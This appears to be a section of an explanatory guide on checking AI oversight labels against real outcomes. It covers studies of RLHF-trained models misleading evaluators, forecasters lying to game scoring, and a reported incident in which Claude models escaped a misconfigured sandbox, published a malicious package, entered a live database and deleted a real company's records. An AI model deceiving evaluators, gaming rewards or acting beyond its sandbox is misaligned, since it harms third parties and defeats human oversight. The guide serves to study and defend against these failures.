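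In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened produces a policy that makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or both. An agent might hide the error message from a failed backup, or spend time on a reassuring log that the user doesn't need.

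Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

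| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The trained story model invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests while failing other tests. A detector that had almost perfectly identified a deliberately planted fault in another language model did no better than chance here.

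A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found major flaws in the training. The program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so training could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for being true. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

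They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Both models received the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the text that had been missing before, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from access to the whole story.

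Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in that last test. Their definition excludes cases where reward rises and accuracy stays flat, but those cases would still fit the original concern that models become more convincing without becoming more correct.

The original study's first author defended the story's absence by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only one of the three versions.

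The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training with human feedback makes models misleading. Its results with people are still relevant to labels that nobody can check, because the reward model had no access to the facts, and training with it produced answers that also misled people who had the story but little time to read it.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a more recent study, suggests which features such training might reward. People who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. The study shows a weakness in the labels, but it didn't train a model on these ratings, so it doesn't show that a system exploited the weakness. Still, a model can easily make an answer longer, more formal and more heavily cited without checking a fact.

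The shopping experiment described earlier is more direct evidence, because people rated two assistants nearly the same until they learned what they had bought. Simulated hindsight and foresight approval, compared in an earlier section, each address part of this problem.

Giving the labeller more information has the clearest support, from the rise in accuracy to 72%.

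## Checking labels against a few real outcomes

Training can exploit an error that all the labels share, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal it. Overseers can find such an error by carrying out a few of the actions and comparing the results with the labels. If they choose those actions well, they can also use the results to correct the estimates for actions that nobody carries out.

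### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a team simulates a robot policy in 1,000 scenes, and the policy succeeds in 62% of them. The team then runs the policy in 50 other scenes, once in the simulator and once on the real robot for each scene. In these matched pairs, the policy succeeds 60% of the time in simulation and 50% in reality. It succeeds only in simulation in seven pairs and only in reality in two.

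Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of results. Let f be the simulated result for a scene and Y the real one, each 1 for success or 0 for failure. The real success rate is the simulated rate minus the average gap:

E[Y] = E[f] − E[f − Y]

The many simulated runs give a precise estimate of the first term, and the pairs estimate the second. With N simulated runs and n pairs, the estimate is

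μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

The gap here is (7 − 2) / 50 = 10 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 62% − 10% = 52%. This correction gives the right rate on average, however bad the simulator is, as long as the team drew both sets of scenes at random from the same population.

The variance of the estimate is Var(f) / N + Var(f − Y) / n. The gap, f − Y, is 1 or −1 in nine of the 50 pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 9/50 − 0.1² = 0.17. The total is 0.2356 / 1,000 + 0.17 / 50 ≈ 0.0036, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone give a standard error of about 7 points. Without the simulator, the team would need about 69 real trials, 19 more, to get the same standard error of 6 points.

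Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even a million simulated runs would only lower the standard error from 6.0 to 5.8 points.

A constant bias does no harm, because the correction removes it. What matters is how consistently the simulator errs, as these variations on the example show. All three have the same 10-point gap:

| Pairs that succeed only in simulation | Only in reality | Standard error | Real trials that would do as well |
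|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 points | 123 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.0 points | 69 |
| 15 | 10 | 10.0 points | 25 |

In the last row, the simulated results are unrelated to the real ones, and the correction makes the estimate worse than one based on the 50 real trials alone. In general, the method helps only if the gap between simulated and real results varies less than the real results do and there are enough simulated runs.

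A refinement called power tuning avoids the loss in the last row by giving the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as part of a growing literature that corrects automated judges of language models with a few human ratings. The weighted estimate is

real mean − λ × (simulated mean on the pairs − simulated mean on the other runs)

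Setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulator, and λ = 1 gives the estimate above. The best λ in the original example is about 0.63, which gives 51% with a standard error of 5.4 points. In the last row of the table, the best λ is 0. With unlimited simulation, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the simulated and real results in the pairs. The variance therefore falls by a quarter when r is 0.5 and by about four fifths when r is 0.9.

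### What robot and driving studies saved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph to run the same test in a physics simulator. They tested one policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate on the other objects.

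With 60 matched pairs and 700 additional simulations, the correlation was 0.72 and the confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. On average, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth.

When they tested the second policy from only the three easiest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results apparently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in an easy position. A correlation measured on a varied set of tasks may therefore not hold for a narrower set.

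An engineer can sometimes raise the correlation without running more real trials. Badithela's team used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

Driving data gave a much larger gain. *Sim2Val* (2025) used control variates, an older technique that weights the simulator the way power tuning does. Its simulator reconstructed real drives, and its measurements correlated with the real ones at above 0.9. For one measure, the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 matched episodes were as informative as 807 real ones. But reconstructing real drives is probably an easier test, like replaying recorded robot actions.

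Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few matched pairs, because the variance is estimated. Their intervals remain valid for small samples. When a team has no matched pairs, *X4Val* (2026) trains a model on the unmatched data to replace the simulator in the correction.

### Why a correction may not carry over

A gap measured on one policy can be wrong for another. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight robot policies in a world model and in the LIBERO simulator, which served as the reference. A standard video model underrated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, while its average error across all eight was 8.3 points.

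Ctrl-World, the video model that often showed false completions, errs the other way. The line that Li and colleagues fitted to its results is

predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

The simulator shows about 18% success for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, but 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. If a team measured the 8-point gap on an early policy and subtracted it from a much better policy's score, they would underrate the better policy by about 7 points. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for new validation after a policy update, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

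Simulated users can cause the same problem for language-model agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three evaluation suites in the study detected the favouritism. Matched sessions with real users could reveal it if the team collects them for every agent it compares.

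### How forecasts about untaken actions reward lying

Matched pairs test a simulator on cases that someone chose to run. A forecaster who influences that choice can avoid being tested.

Suppose an overseer can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. A forecaster knows both probabilities. The overseer takes the action with the higher forecast and penalizes the forecaster by the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

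If the forecaster is honest, the overseer takes A. The forecast of 0.5 is the best possible, but its expected penalty is still 0.25 because A succeeds only half the time. If the forecaster gives A a 5% chance, the overseer takes B, for which the honest forecast of 0.1 has an expected penalty of only 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The lie reduces the forecaster's expected penalty by almost two thirds, but it also reduces the overseer's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

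The records would not expose the lie, because the false forecast for A is never checked against an outcome. They would show a forecaster whose 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time. Training a guardrail only on how well it predicted the actions that ran would similarly reward it for blocking whatever is hard to predict.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which experts earn money for improving an existing forecast. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees with the wind forecast but thinks the solar one should be 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind and the expert will earn nothing, having made no improvement to that forecast. By claiming that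 wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to choose solar and expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

### Restoring honesty with random choices

The remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken, and to divide the score by that chance. Let R(a) be the probability that the overseer takes action a, pₐ the forecast for it and y its outcome. The charge when a is taken is

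(pₐ − y)² / R(a)

The expected charge is then

Σₐ R(a) × E[(pₐ − y)²] / R(a) = Σₐ E[(pₐ − y)²]

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. Each forecast affects only its own term. If the true probability is q, that term equals q(1 − q) + (pₐ − q)², which is smallest when the forecast is q. (The division works like the importance weights in off-policy evaluation.)

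Both parts of the remedy are necessary. This table shows the forecaster's expected charge when the overseer takes the action with the worse forecast 5% of the time:

| Rule | Honest forecasts | Giving A a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the better forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Random choice, ordinary charge | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Random choice, charge divided by R(a) | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

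They also prove that every scoring rule needs the random choice in a market with several forecasters. If the overseer will certainly not take some action, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs.

### What a 5% chance costs

In the example, the overseer now takes B 5% of the time, which lowers the success rate from 50% to 48%. That loss is small, but it would be large if the unwanted action destroyed the only copy of a user's files.

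The scores also become erratic when an action is unlikely to be taken. A forecast of 10% for an action that then succeeds normally receives a penalty of 0.81. If the action had a 5% chance of being taken, the penalty is 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2, and at 1% it would be 81. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, similarly shows that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit as the chance of an action approaches zero.

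Learning is also slow. An overseer needs about 1,200 decisions to collect 60 outcomes of an action that has a 5% chance of being executed. These random executions also supply some of the outcomes that selective labels leave out.

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested the incentives on simulated learning agents that forecast the contents of two urns. With random choices and rescaled scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always took the action with the best forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the decision maker, although the decisions were still often surprisingly good.

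An overseer can avoid random choices in two ways. One is to ask a single expert to recommend an action and pay them according to how well it turns out, but this doesn't produce reliable forecasts for the other actions. The other, from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to have forecasters compete on accuracy in a zero-sum contest. The paper proves that this removes their incentive to influence the decision, and the method worked in a toy environment. If all the forecasters made the same error about an action that wasn't taken, the overseer would still not notice it.

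None of these scores accounts for a forecaster who has a stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the indoor venue. The mayor can offset the forecaster's stake with an extra payment, but only if the mayor knows how large that stake is. An agent rewarded for finishing a task has such a stake when it forecasts the harm from its own actions, so a separate forecaster is probably safer.

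### Actions too harmful to try

For some actions, even a 1% chance is too high. An overseer can then run something similar and infer the rest:

| What runs | With the backup folder | What the overseer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The action in a sandbox | Delete the folder on a cloned disk | The clone behaves like the real disk, the harm would show there, and the agent would act the same way on the real one |
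| A reversible version | Hide the folder for ten weeks and see whether anyone asks for it | Someone who needs a file will ask, and ten weeks is long enough |
| A milder stand-in | Delete a random 1% of the files | The harm from the whole can be worked out from the harm from a part |

Hiding the folder comes closest to measuring what the user will need. But it frees no space, so it doesn't test that benefit. It may also do harm if an auditor asks for the records during those ten weeks and finds them missing.

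Testing a milder action in place of the imagined one can be badly misleading when the harm is concentrated. Suppose the folder holds 1,000 files and the user will need five of them. About 95% of tests that delete ten files at random would find no harm, although deleting the whole folder is certain to cause it. An overseer who knew that harm grows in proportion to the number of files deleted could scale up the results of many such tests, but a single test that finds no harm is almost no evidence that deleting the folder is safe.

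### When a simulated exercise was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the sandbox assumptions failed. In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth after discovering that the search had missed some.

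Overseers should therefore check that the sandbox is isolated. Before an exercise starts, an engineer can try to reach outside addresses from within it and confirm that every attempt fails.

An agent may behave differently outside a test environment, even if the environment is perfectly isolated. Anthropic rebuilt the hacking scenario as a real simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may do it less often on systems they believe are real.

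Overseers also can't assume that a model will stop once it knows it has reached a real system. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

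An agent's claim that its environment is simulated also affected the labels. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which made that claim, and about 50% when it could not. Whoever labels the harm should get the facts about the environment from the engineers who run it, not from the agent.

### An audit procedure

An overseer who relies on labels for imagined or blocked actions could check them as follows:

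1. Fix the versions of the policy, the simulator and the scorer. Write down the largest acceptable error, the number of trials and the result that will stop the use of the labels.
2. Draw cases at random from those where the labels will be used, under the current policy. Draw extra cases from the simulated successes and the highest scores, where exploitation is most likely, and record each case's chance of selection so that the analysis can correct for it.
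3. Run the cases for real, or use the closest safe version. Someone who hasn't seen the label should record the outcome, after enough time for delayed harm to appear.
4. Compare the results with the written rule, and repeat the audit after every significant update to the policy.

The number of trials needed depends on which error matters. If pairs disagree as often as in the first example, measuring the average gap to within 10 points takes about 65 pairs, and to within 5 points about 260. For rare errors, if n checks find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So if 60 simulated successes all turn out to be real, fewer than about 5% of such labels are false, with the same confidence. An overseer who wants to stop early should use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, because ordinary tests produce more false alarms the more often someone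 checks the results.

The stopping rule should suspend the labels unless real outcomes show that they are accurate enough. In the first example, the simulator overstated success by 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 21. A rule that rejects the simulator only if the gap differs significantly from zero would keep it. If the largest acceptable gap is 10 points, a safer rule suspends the labels until the whole interval lies below 10. One confirmed case of irreversible harm among the actions labelled safe should be enough to stop, as should any sign that a sandbox has reached a real system.

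*CriticHack* (2026) shows what such an audit can find. It trained robot policies in simulation with either a learned reward called Robometer or a reward for completing the task. It then ran 120 real trials for each reward and 120 for the original policy, in random order and with a criterion for harm set in advance. The robot handled the wrong object in 8.3% of trials under the original policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the completion reward.

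Checking Robometer against real outcomes before training would have given a warning. On videos of the original policy's 120 real trials, it scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34).
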